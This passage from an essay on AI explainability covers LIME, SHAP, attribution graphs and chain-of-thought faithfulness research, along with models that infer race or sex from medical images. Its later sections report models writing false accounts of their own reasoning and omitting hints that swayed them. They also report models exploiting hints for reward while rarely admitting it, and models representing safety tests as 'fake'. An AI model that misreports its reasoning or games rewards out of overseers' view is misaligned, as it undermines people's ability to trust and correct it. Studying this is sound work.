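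Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, also describe a mathematical argument against Rudin, which they attribute to Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues. Readable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best readable model cannot be better than the best model overall and may be worse. This is true, but it doesn't show how large any difference is, or that a developer with limited data would find the best model overall. Rudin answers that when many models do about equally well on a task, at least one of them is often readable. Somebody still has to find that model, and she complains that researchers now learn deep learning but not how to build interpretable models.

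Rudin concedes that some high-stakes decisions might require a black box, although she had not come across one. She also accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but thinks developers can build some interpretability into image models without losing those gains. Some researchers remain unconvinced that interpretable models can match black boxes in general. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, still list the weaker performance of some transparent models among the technical problems researchers have to overcome.

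Babic and Cohen would make a readable model the default and let developers use an opaque one if there is evidence that it is more suitable. That seems right for data with named inputs, because the developer can train both kinds of model and measure the difference. If the opaque model would save lives, London's objection to a blanket preference for simpler models applies. Babic and Cohen would still give up some accuracy for readability in criminal justice and organ allocation, where people may want to appeal decisions.

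### Explaining one prediction afterwards

LIME is a popular method for explaining a model that nobody can read. The name stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", and Marco Ribeiro and his colleagues published it in 2016. To explain a prediction, LIME creates many altered copies of the case and records the model's output for each. For a photograph, it might hide different patches of the picture. It then fits a simple model to these outputs, giving the most weight to the copies that most resemble the original. It chooses the simple model g that makes this sum as small as possible:

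Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

Here f is the opaque model, z is an altered copy of the original case, and π(z) measures how close the two are. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, such as the number of inputs g uses. The weights in g show which inputs mattered near this case.

Another method, SHAP, uses the Shapley value, which game theorists devised to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. An input's Shapley value is how much adding it changes the prediction, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be added.

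Suppose a hiring model predicts that the average applicant will stay for 20 months, and that an applicant who uses Firefox and lives nearby will stay for 35. If the model's average prediction is 23 months for Firefox users and 26 for people who live nearby, there are two possible orders:

| Order | Firefox adds | Short commute adds |
|---|---|---|
| Browser first | 3 | 12 |
| Commute first | 9 | 6 |
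| Average (Shapley value) | 6 | 9 |

The two values add up to the 15 months by which this applicant exceeds the average, but they don't show how the inputs interact. Firefox adds 9 months if the program has already taken into account that she lives nearby, and only 3 if it hasn't, but the explanation gives a single figure of 6.

*Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) uses an example from the computer scientist Tim Miller to illustrate a limit of any method that assigns one weight to each input. Someone who hears that a creature has six legs and four wings may think it is a bee. If he then hears that it has three wings, he will assume it lost one, but if it has two, he may decide it is a fly. He will call it a spider only if it has eight legs and no wings. A fixed weight for legs and another for wings cannot describe how he decides.

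### Wolves, huskies and flutes

Ribeiro's model that identified wolves by the snow in the background was a test with a known answer. Watson (2021), in *Explaining Black Box Algorithms*, notes that the researchers deliberately chose training photographs with snow in every picture of a wolf and in no picture of a husky. When the model mistook a husky in the snow for a wolf, LIME could show that the snow was responsible. Snow went with wolves because of this selection and not, as the usual story has it, because of where photographers find wolves.

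This is good evidence that LIME can reveal a strong, visible shortcut, but weaker evidence that a doctor would find a shortcut nobody had planted. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Julius Adebayo and others, which found that post hoc explanations may fail to reveal spurious correlations the user did not already know of. Those are the correlations a hospital would most need to find.

Many explanations of image models are saliency maps, which colour the parts of a picture that most influenced the output. Rudin gives an example in which a map showing why a picture might contain a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as one showing why it might contain a flute. She says that such maps tend to highlight edges, whatever the answer. Someone who saw only the husky map would probably find it convincing, since it highlights the dog. A simple precaution is to compare it with the map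 for a wrong answer.

Adebayo and another group of colleagues had proposed checks on saliency maps in 2018. According to Hatherley and colleagues, Adebayo's group found that post hoc methods could produce reassuring explanations even for completely untrained models. An untrained network has learned nothing, so if a method produces much the same map for it as for a trained network, the map cannot show what the trained network learned. Failing this check discredits a method, but not necessarily other methods, and developers can run the check on whatever method they plan to use.

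### Matching the output for the wrong reasons

Rudin argues that every post hoc explanation must be wrong to some extent, because if it matched the model perfectly, people could use the explanation and discard the model. But an inaccurate explanation can still be useful. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare these explanations to Newton's physics, which engineers use every day although it fails at very large and very small scales. Engineers know these limits, but Mittelstadt and colleagues complained in 2019 that researchers generally avoided testing and documenting the limits of their explanations.

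An explanation can also match a model's outputs closely while using different inputs. The news organization ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS scores in which race mattered, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin thinks this may have been a mistake, because COMPAS does not seem to be linear and may use age and criminal history but not race. Both are correlated with race, so a linear model could attribute their effects to race.

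The same technique can make a model look better than it is. *The Bouncer Problem* (2019) describes work by Aïvodji and colleagues, who built simple models that imitated a black box but were fairer than the original. A company could present such an imitation as the explanation of its decisions. Anyone who found a case where the two models disagreed could prove the deception, but an applicant usually sees only one decision and one explanation.

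Even an honest company has to make choices that affect the explanation. For LIME, it has to decide how similar the altered copies should be to the original case. On the age curve for pneumonia, for example, the risk is flat up to the age of 50 and rises steeply after 66. Comparing a man of 45 with people aged 43 to 47 would show that age makes no difference to his prediction, while comparing him with people aged 20 to 90 would show that it matters a great deal. Watson reproduces a graph in which changing the range leads to vastly different explanations of one function at one point.

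*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) concludes that a company in dispute with an applicant could choose whichever explanation suited it without anyone noticing. It also argues that in most cases, anyone testing the explanations would do better to test the model's decisions directly, which would make the explanations redundant. This second argument is a good one for an auditor who can run the model thousands of times, but it is less help to an applicant who has only her own case.

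### Babic and Cohen's objection

Babic and Cohen call explainable AI a "bait and switch" because people ask for the reasons behind a decision and receive a different model's approximation of them. In their analogy, a prisoner asks a court clerk why the judge denied him parole. The clerk looks through that morning's cases and notices that everyone who received parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison. The prisoner had not, so the clerk gives that as the reason. But if all the successful prisoners had worn blue T-shirts, that would have fitted the decisions just as well.

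A false reason may lead the prisoner to spend a year earning a diploma that makes no difference. Babic and Cohen illustrate this problem with an imaginary law school that selects students by college grades and admission test scores. The school uses a neural network and explains its decisions with a straight-line approximation. The line fits well for applicants with average test scores, but an applicant with a very high score would conclude that she needs a grade average of about 3.0, when the network requires 3.4.

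The comparison with the clerk is partly unfair to LIME, because the clerk only looks at past decisions, whereas LIME changes the inputs and runs the model again. A clerk who could do this would ask the judge about the same prisoner in a different shirt and find that the shirt was irrelevant. The law school example is stronger because it shows that an explanation based on real queries can still mislead someone who applies it to cases too different from those it fits. LIME would normally fit a new line for that applicant, but she would still need to know how far she could rely on it.

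The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has argued that the reasons given for a decision need only be legitimate. A bank could justify refusing a loan by pointing to the applicant's low income, even if the model had relied on something else. Babic and Cohen reply that the applicant needs the real reason to know what to change. They accept that judges often cannot identify their own motives, and that the law cannot demand the impossible of them. But developers can often build a model whose reasons anyone can read, so Babic and Cohen see no excuse for accepting less than the real reason.

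The best reply comes from Hatherley and colleagues, responding to an earlier version of the argument. They point out that scientists learn from idealized models that are literally false, and that a post hoc explanation can likewise give people a working understanding of a system. They cite a 2021 experiment by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin, in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its inputs did. They also cite radiologists who detected lung lesions more accurately with saliency maps. But accuracy does not always improve, as with the biased models that misled hospital clinicians.

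This reply answers part of the objection. If an explanation helps an applicant predict what the model will do when her grades improve, she can act on it even though it omits most of the calculation. But whether it helps has to be tested for each method and model, and an explanation that fails the test is no use to her. Hatherley and colleagues concede in a footnote that insincere justifications cannot reliably guide action.

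In a 2025 Jotwell review of Babic and Cohen's article, the legal scholar Nicholson Price mentions another option, which is to let people try many changes and see the results. An applicant who could enter a grade average of 3.4 and watch the decision change would not need an approximation.

### Finding a pattern nobody suspects

Suppose a hospital is choosing between an additive model and a neural network, and both have learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. With the additive model, a doctor can find the asthma curve before any patient arrives, see how much it subtracts from the predicted risk, and ask for it to be removed.

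With the neural network, the doctor might instead see an explanation for each patient. For a 40-year-old woman with asthma, the explanation might list the patient's age and normal breathing rate as the main reasons for a low risk. Both reasons are sensible, so the doctor would have her plausible link. But if the list stopped there, or if the method had assigned part of asthma's effect to wheezing because the two often occur together, the doctor would not learn that the asthma had also lowered the network's risk estimate.

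The developers could look for the problem across all patients. For example, a partial dependence plot shows how the network's average prediction changes with one input, much like the curve in an additive model. It would probably reveal the asthma pattern. But because it shows an average, it could hide the effect of an input that lowers the predicted risk for some patients and raises it for others.

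The doctor could also change "asthma" to "no" in the patient's record and see the predicted risk go up. This would work regardless of the explanation, but she would have to suspect asthma first. The researchers in the 1990s suspected it only because another program had produced a written rule about it. That program had no rule about chest pain, and nobody in the project thought to check chest pain.

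## Explaining the inferences of large language models

A doctor could change "asthma" to "no" because the hospital's records had a field for asthma. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, instead takes ordinary text, cut into short pieces called tokens. If she gives it a page of notes about a patient, she can delete the sentence that mentions asthma, but another sentence may mention an inhaler, which could still suggest asthma. Rewording the notes without changing the facts may also change the answer.

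The steps between the notes and the answer are also harder to describe in a language model than in an additive model. Each curve in an additive model is labeled with the input it represents, but a language model turns its tokens into long lists of unlabeled numbers and transforms them many times.

A stated reason, on the other hand, is easy to get. The model will write a fluent reason for its answer and, on request, another for the opposite answer. In 2020, Bansal and colleagues had to write their arguments for wrong answers by hand, but a language model can now produce such arguments in seconds. If a believable connection is enough to meet the plausible-link requirement, the requirement will exclude almost nothing.

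To get more than a believable story, researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine the numbers inside the model and try to work out what it computes. Everyone else can read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer.

### From neurons to an attribution graph

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each by passing lists of numbers that represent the text through a series of layers. In each layer, a part called attention moves information from one place in the text to another, and simple units called neurons process the information at each place. A neuron usually responds to several unrelated things, so a single label rarely fits it.

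Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which their employer, Anthropic, had released in October 2024. Their method has five steps:

1. They train a second network to reproduce the neurons' work with 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many of them respond to one recognizable concept.
2. They read passages of text that activate a feature and give it a label, such as "Texas".
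3. They run the model on one text with the features in place of the neurons. They leave the original model's attention as it was, and add a correction wherever the features fail to reproduce the original numbers.
4. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, drop the weak contributions, and group similar features by hand. The resulting diagram is an attribution graph.
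5. They go back to the original model, suppress a group of features, and see whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

In the researchers' introductory example, the model correctly completed the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The model could also have answered correctly by memorizing the sentence, so the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar sentence about Oakland. The model then wrote "Sacramento".

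The second network only approximates the model, like the post hoc explanations that Rudin distrusts, so the last step, replacing Texas with California, is important. It is the same kind of test as changing an applicant's browser, except that the researchers made the change inside the model. Getting a specific new answer, as predicted, is also stronger evidence than losing the old one would have been, since many kinds of damage could cause that loss.

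The graph also contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. The model was working out the answer in two steps and, at the same time, associating the two cities directly. The researchers found such parallel paths in almost every text they examined, so an answer will often have more than one reason.

### How the model adds 36 and 59

The graph for "36+59=" has two main paths. One estimates the sum. Its features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other path deals only with the last digits, and its features represent that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

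The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as taught in school. But when they traced the answer in that conversation, they found the same features as before. They attribute the mismatch to training, in which the model learned one way of adding and separately learned to imitate the explanations of addition that people write, with nothing to make the two agree.

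The model's reply is a good explanation of why 36 and 59 make 95, but a false report of how the model computed the answer. This does no harm in arithmetic, because anyone can confirm the answer by carrying the 1. A doctor rarely has such a conclusive way to check a diagnosis, and so has more reason to care whether the stated method was the real one.

Tracing also showed a link that few people would have guessed between addition and citations. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active when the model predicted the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so adding 36 to 1959 gives the right year, 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for adding a 9 and a 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

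### A diagnosis in steps

One of the medical examples describes a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model had to name one other symptom to ask about, and chose visual disturbances, which are a sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy.

The word "preeclampsia" did not appear in the description, but the model's preeclampsia features were active. Pregnancy contributed most to their activation, followed by blood pressure. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, which could also explain the pain, were active too. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's most likely suggestion became decreased appetite, which is common in those disorders.

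This is close to the comparison of explanations that Brennan-Marquez wants judges to make. But the example is a textbook case, and the researchers warn that it does not justify trusting a model's medical answers without a human expert.

In a less clear-cut example, a 45-year-old man had fatigue, worsening breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. It wrote that chest pain could indicate acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, and that knowing whether he had it would significantly change the diagnostic approach. A doctor would probably accept this explanation. In the graph, the man's swollen ankles and breathlessness contributed to the features for heart failure, but his symptoms contributed at most weakly to the features for acute coronary syndrome. The researchers could not tell whether the model had weighed one diagnosis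 against the other.

### What the graphs leave out

The researchers report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for "about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. The published examples are successes, and even those capture only a small fraction of what the model computed. Hospital notes are usually longer and more ambiguous than these examples, so the success rate would probably be lower for a doctor.

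The method also takes the model's attention as given, so a graph cannot show why the model used one sentence of the notes and ignored another. Nor does it explain why something did not happen. When the researchers studied a trick that got the model to start giving bomb-making instructions, the graph did not show why the features for refusing had stayed inactive. Likewise, if a patient turned out to have a disease the model never mentioned, a graph would not show the doctor why the model had left it out.

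### Several circuits for one task

A circuit is a part of a model that carries out a particular task. More than one circuit may pass researchers' tests for the same task, although researchers often speak of "the" circuit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) studied networks small enough to examine exhaustively and found several circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations of a single circuit.

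In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in GPT-2, an early language model. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The researchers found one set of connections that could do this alone, then searched for another while penalizing any overlap with the first.

| | First set | Second set |
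|---|---|---|
| Connections, out of roughly 32,500 | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Correct answers using only this set | 100% | 100% |
| Correct answers using everything else | 46% | 46% |

The two sets had only 96 connections in common. Without either set, the rest of the model did no better than guessing between the two names. A researcher who had found only one set, whichever it was, would have had good evidence that it was the mechanism. Chen and colleagues still regard such circuits as meaningful, but consider each only one of many ways to perform the task.

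Two different circuits may also do the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five models for a simple copying task, varying how common the copied words were. The circuits for common words looked different from those for rare words, but circuits also differed when the researchers repeated a search under the same conditions. Connections found with one group of words still helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model, a shared core achieved at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. The differences seemed to come from the search method rather than the models.

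If that holds for harder tasks, the criticism does more damage to claims about which neurons made a diagnosis than to claims about which facts the model used. Every circuit that researchers might find could use the fact that the patient is pregnant, but the circuits could not all consist of the same twelve neurons. However, diagnosing patients is very different from copying words, and a model might use different mechanisms for different patients. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) raises this possibility for language tasks, pointing out that the usual methods return one circuit without checking whether the model treats all the examples alike.

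Even a successful intervention must be interpreted with care. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked a small model to choose the right capital city from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Yet there was no evidence that the selected neurons held knowledge of any particular capital. Their values were nearly the same for every question, and giving them the values they had in questions about other countries changed nothing.

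In a second test, Yavuz used two-step questions, such as a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is Scar. When Yavuz replaced the values of 12 neurons with their values from a simpler question, whose answer was Simba, the model preferred Simba. Replacing neuron values changed the answer in this way for 28 of the 32 combinations of model and question. In 17 of those 28, two non-overlapping groups of neurons could each produce the change alone. If a company tells a hospital that it has found its model's preeclampsia neurons, the hospital should ask what happens when those neurons are given their values from a different patient.

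### Words the model has not written

Some of the progress in 2026 has been in naming what is going on inside a model. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which translates the numbers at an intermediate layer into a list of words. It relies on an average:

J = average of ∂(numbers at the last layer) / ∂(numbers at this layer)

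The fraction measures how much the last layer's numbers would move if this layer's numbers moved slightly. The researchers average it over 1,000 texts and many positions in each to get J. They then multiply this layer's current numbers by J and apply the model's usual step for choosing a token, which gives every token a score. The top-scoring tokens are those that numbers like these tend to make the model write, now or later.

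When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for instance, the lens produced "halfway" and "done", although neither word appeared in the instructions or the reply. In safety tests, the lens sometimes produced "fake" and "fictional", apparently because the model represented the situation as a test. Suppressing those representations could lead to harmful behaviour that the model had not shown before, which is evidence that they affected what it did.

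A doctor could use such a list to see whether a model had considered a disease it did not mention. But the basic lens finds only concepts that fit in a single token, and many disease names may not. The lists are also mostly unreadable in the first third of the model, and according to Anthropic, the representations they reveal are not involved in most of what a model does, including recalling simple facts. And a list of concepts does not show how the model combined them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly says that features in general describe what a model represents, and that researchers need circuits to explain how the model uses those representations.

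### Reasoning written before the answer

The model described carrying the 1 after it had already given its answer, so the description could not have affected the sum. Many models also write a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. The model uses these steps as input when it writes the rest, so they may help produce the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues found that the steps a language model writes out sometimes match its computation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, it wrote that it used the square root of 64, and a graph of its computation showed that it had. But when it had to find the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and the graph showed no sign of any real calculation.

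In another version, the user asked for five times the cosine and said they had got 4 by hand. The model divided 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model's claimed calculation changed to match it. In the square root problem, the model got 8 for the square root of 64 whatever answer the user suggested.

### Planted hints

Researchers can look for this behaviour without examining the model's internal workings. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint has probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

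Anthropic carried out the best-known experiment of this kind in 2025, using six types of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a reader who took length as a sign of care would have been misled.

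Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose developers had mostly published them for anyone to run. He used 498 questions, and every hint pointed to a wrong answer. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Another language model judged whether the reasoning in each case had acknowledged depending on the hint, and found that about 70 percent had. The rate varied from 40 percent for the worst model to 90 percent for the best, and had little to do with a model's size. It also depended on the hint:

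| What the hint said | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this was the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question listed this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

(The sixth hint, moving the favoured answer to the top of the list, rarely worked.)

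These figures vary between experiments and with the method of judging. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75 percent in Young's experiment, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. On identical texts, a procedure that relied first on keywords found that 97 percent of the affected reasoning acknowledged the professor, compared with the judge's 54 percent. The two methods can disagree because reasoning that mentions the professor may still present her opinion as irrelevant.

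The hint from the professor is the most relevant to medicine. A referral letter may say that one doctor suspects pneumonia, and a model might adopt that opinion and then support it with the patient's symptoms. A second doctor who consulted the model would think she had two independent opinions when she had only one.

People who see only the final answer may learn even less. By a rough keyword count, about 88 percent of the models' reasoning traces mentioned the hint, but only 29 percent of their final answers did. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, though a short answer naturally leaves out much of the preceding reasoning.

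Hints are artificial, but the problem also occurs without them. For example, a model may give the same answer when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked whether it is shorter, with a different argument each time. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) studied ordinary questions and found that models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but still not entirely faithful.

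### Omission and monitoring

A model's written reasoning can omit a hint and still be true in what it includes. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that any written account of a model's computation must leave things out because the computation is so complicated. When they replaced reasoning that had failed the hint test with three dots, the answer changed up to 60 percent of the time in some settings, so the written steps had affected the answer even though they were incomplete.

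The models also answered the same questions many times. With 16 attempts, one small model had nearly a 90 percent chance of mentioning the professor at least once, although two others stayed below 50 percent. More attempts made little difference for a hint hidden in the question's data, so brevity alone seems less likely to explain why the models left that hint out.

They are right that the test is narrow. But a doctor or a loan officer usually reads one explanation, not sixteen, and it may leave out the factor that decided the case. An American lender that gave an applicant three true but minor reasons and left out the main one would break the law.

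For some purposes, a model's reasoning only has to be monitorable, meaning that someone who reads it can notice when the model is doing something wrong. This is easier if the model cannot do the wrong thing without writing it down. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested this idea on eleven models, including GPT-5.5. All of them followed simple hints about the answer to some extent, often without saying so. When a hint took several steps to work out, most of the models chose the hinted answer hardly more often than they did without it. They may have been unable to decode the complex hints, or less inclined to use them once they had to reason about them openly, and the experiment could not distinguish these explanations.

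Readers may therefore have less reason to worry about hidden reasoning when that reasoning is difficult. But a surname or a colleague's opinion can influence an answer without step-by-step reasoning, and those are the influences a judge or a doctor would most want to know about.

Training can also change a model's monitorability. Young reports that in Anthropic's research, some training led models to exploit hints for a reward, and the models mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time. A good monitorability result for one model is therefore weak evidence about its successor.

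### What a reader can still check

An attribution graph can show the link in the model, but only in the minority of cases where the method works and a specialist has time to use it. Written reasoning is available in every case, but it usually describes a link in the world, which may not be the one the model used. The man with swollen ankles had both kinds of explanation, and only the written one made clear sense.

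A decision-maker can still judge the written reasoning as an argument, whoever or whatever produced it. She can look up the facts it cites, which is worth doing even when they sound right, because language models sometimes invent sources. Lindsey and colleagues found some evidence that one such invention happened because the model recognized an author's name and wrongly treated this as a sign that it could name one of the author's papers.

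She can also check the steps without an attribution graph. A calculator gives the cosine of 23,423 as about 0.76 in radians or 0.92 in degrees, so the model's 0.8 is wrong either way. For some problems, developers can have a model write a short computer program and use the program's output as the answer. The program is a faithful account of how the computer got from the stated problem to the answer, though someone still has to check that the program describes the right problem. Young notes that this does not work for open-ended questions, which include many medical and legal questions.

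Suppose the police give a model the travel records of 10,000 passengers, and it picks out a man who, like the defendant in *United States v. Sokolow*, paid in cash and stayed only two days. A judge can confirm these facts and weigh them together without knowing how the model found him. But she should ask how many records it searched, because among 10,000 travellers a few innocent people may well fit that description.

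She cannot tell from the written argument whether the model would have picked the same man under a different surname, or which facts it left out. To find out, someone still has to repeat the search with the name changed and read the man's file.

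## Accurate predictions from patterns nobody recognises

The judge can have the search repeated under a different surname because she knows what a surname is and where to find it in the file. But some models make accurate predictions from medical images using patterns that nobody can identify. Someone satisfied with tested reliability would accept these predictions, but someone who insists on a plausible link would have to refuse them.

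### Race in a chest X-ray

Radiologists generally assume that they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, using three collections of more than 200,000 images each. The researchers treat self-reported race as a social category, not a biological one. They studied Asian, Black and White patients because the other groups were too small or recorded too inconsistently.

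Across the three groups, the main models had AUCs between 0.97 and 0.99 on new patients from the same collection, and between 0.91 and 0.98 on patients from a different one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Other models could also identify race from X-rays of the hand and neck, CT scans of the chest and, less accurately, mammograms.

The researchers then tried to find out how the models predicted race. They tested whether other facts about the patients could predict it, and whether the models still worked on damaged images.

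| What the model had to work with | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole chest X-ray | 0.91–0.99 |
| Body-mass index only | 0.55 or less |
| Diagnoses only | 0.61 or less |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and build together | 0.65 or less |
| X-rays without the brightest areas, such as bone | 0.94–0.96 |
| X-rays with added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred X-rays | 0.64–0.72 |

No single part of the body seemed to explain how the models identified race. In most cases, a model that saw only one ninth of the picture did almost as well as one that saw all of it. Models also identified race well after a filter had removed broad shapes and left only fine detail, even when the pictures were so degraded that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

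These tests rule out several simple explanations, but a model could still be combining many weak cues. Gichoya and colleagues accept that this may be part of the answer. When they tried combining cues themselves, they could include only recorded facts about the patient.

### What has turned up since

Several of the cues found since then concern how hospitals take X-rays. William Lotter's *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) showed that technical settings for taking and processing the images affect predictions of race. Sutariya and Petersen (2026) report in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* that the direction from which the machine takes the picture matters a good deal. Portable machines, which staff use at the bedside, take it from the front. If patients of one race more often have their X-rays taken in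 bed, signs of a bedside X-ray become a proxy for race.

Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, used only the number of pixels of each shade of grey, ignoring the shapes in the picture. Sutariya and Petersen report that these counts alone were enough to identify race. This narrows the search for the pattern behind the predictions, but few people would call the counts an explanation.

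*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) identified changes in an X-ray that shifted a model's estimate that the patient was Black, and had a panel of experts try to interpret them. More visible bones raised the estimate. Larger upper lungs lowered it, although the panel knew of no racial difference in lung volume. A higher collarbone also lowered it. The panel suggested that bedside X-rays might be involved, but noted that doctors' knowledge of bone density would have led them to expect the opposite effect, so they would have had an explanation for that result too.

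In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a program to describe how X-rays that a model confidently labelled White differed from those it confidently labelled Asian. Many of the differences concerned medical devices, such as where the tip of a catheter or breathing tube lay. The X-rays labelled Asian also looked normal more often. Shen and colleagues conclude that models recognise race largely from cues unrelated to biology.

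That may be right, but their evidence is indirect. The program compares two groups of pictures but does not test which differences the model used. It scored 47 percent on 57 comparisons with known answers. Their race model was right only about 75 percent of the time, so it may have relied on cruder cues than the models of 2022.

For ultrasound videos of the heart, by contrast, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models could also predict age and sex at other institutions, but that their predictions of race were less accurate and did not hold up there. Age and sex have known effects on the heart, whereas the race model seemed to infer race from other factors that vary with it.

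### Sex in a photograph of the eye

Eye doctors did not know that a patient's sex could be predicted from a photograph of the retina. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained models on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients. The models predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 on two separate groups of patients. They also estimated age to within about three and a half years on average. Ophthalmologists do no better than chance at identifying a patient's sex from these photographs, according to evidence cited in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*.

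Poplin and colleagues made maps of the image areas that mattered for each prediction. Ophthalmologists looked at 100 images without knowing what the model was predicting, and found that the maps for sex mainly highlighted the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. But the maps came from smaller, weaker networks that the researchers had trained just to produce them. They therefore show which areas those networks used, and the accurate model may have used something else.

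Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) reported in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had replicated the result by June 2020. A year later, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) published another model in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*. The review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* gives its AUC as 0.93. The important area for this model was the fovea, the centre of sharp vision, while for a third model it was again the optic disc. Korot's model was right 86.5 percent of the time on familiar data and 78.6 percent on photographs from elsewhere, so part of what it had learned did not apply to the new photographs.

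In 2026, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still described the features behind these predictions as elusive.

### Learning from labels that look wrong

A 2019 experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues shows how a pattern can be useful for prediction and still mean nothing to people. They changed ordinary photographs very slightly, so that a trained image classifier would mistake what was in them for something else. A picture of a dog might still look exactly like a dog to a person, but the classifier now called it a cat, and the researchers labelled it "cat".

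They did this to a whole set of training pictures, so to a person nearly all the labels looked wrong. A new classifier trained on these pictures did far better than guessing when they tested it on normal photographs with the right labels. Nothing that a person could see in the training pictures would have taught it what a cat looks like, so it must have learned from the tiny changes. Those changes must resemble something in real photographs of cats.

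The experiment shows that a model can predict correctly using only patterns that a person would not notice, though it does not show that the X-ray models do this. A model's accuracy is therefore no evidence that it uses the same features we do. Using such patterns also makes the first classifier vulnerable, because someone who wants to fool it can change its answer without changing anything a person would notice.

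### Refusing the prediction

A doctor loses nothing by refusing to use a model's prediction of race or sex, because she can ask the patient. She does lose something if she refuses when the same kind of model predicts something she doesn't know.

Poplin and colleagues also tried to predict which patients would have a heart attack or another major cardiac event within five years. Their model had an AUC of 0.70 using the retina alone, compared with 0.72 for a standard European risk calculator. Such calculators need information that doctors often lack. In one American registry, fewer than 30 percent of patients had records with everything needed for a ten-year risk score, mostly because cholesterol results were missing. A photograph of the eye is quick, cheap and painless. A doctor who refuses to rely on it may have no full score for the rest of these patients, though she could estimate their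 risk roughly using weight and height in place of cholesterol.

It is hard to say how many patients this would harm. The patient's age alone predicted these events with an AUC of 0.66. The retina also reveals age, so some of the model's success may come from something the doctor already knows. The test included only 150 events, and the model's true AUC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.74. The retina may therefore add a useful amount to what the doctor knows, or almost nothing.

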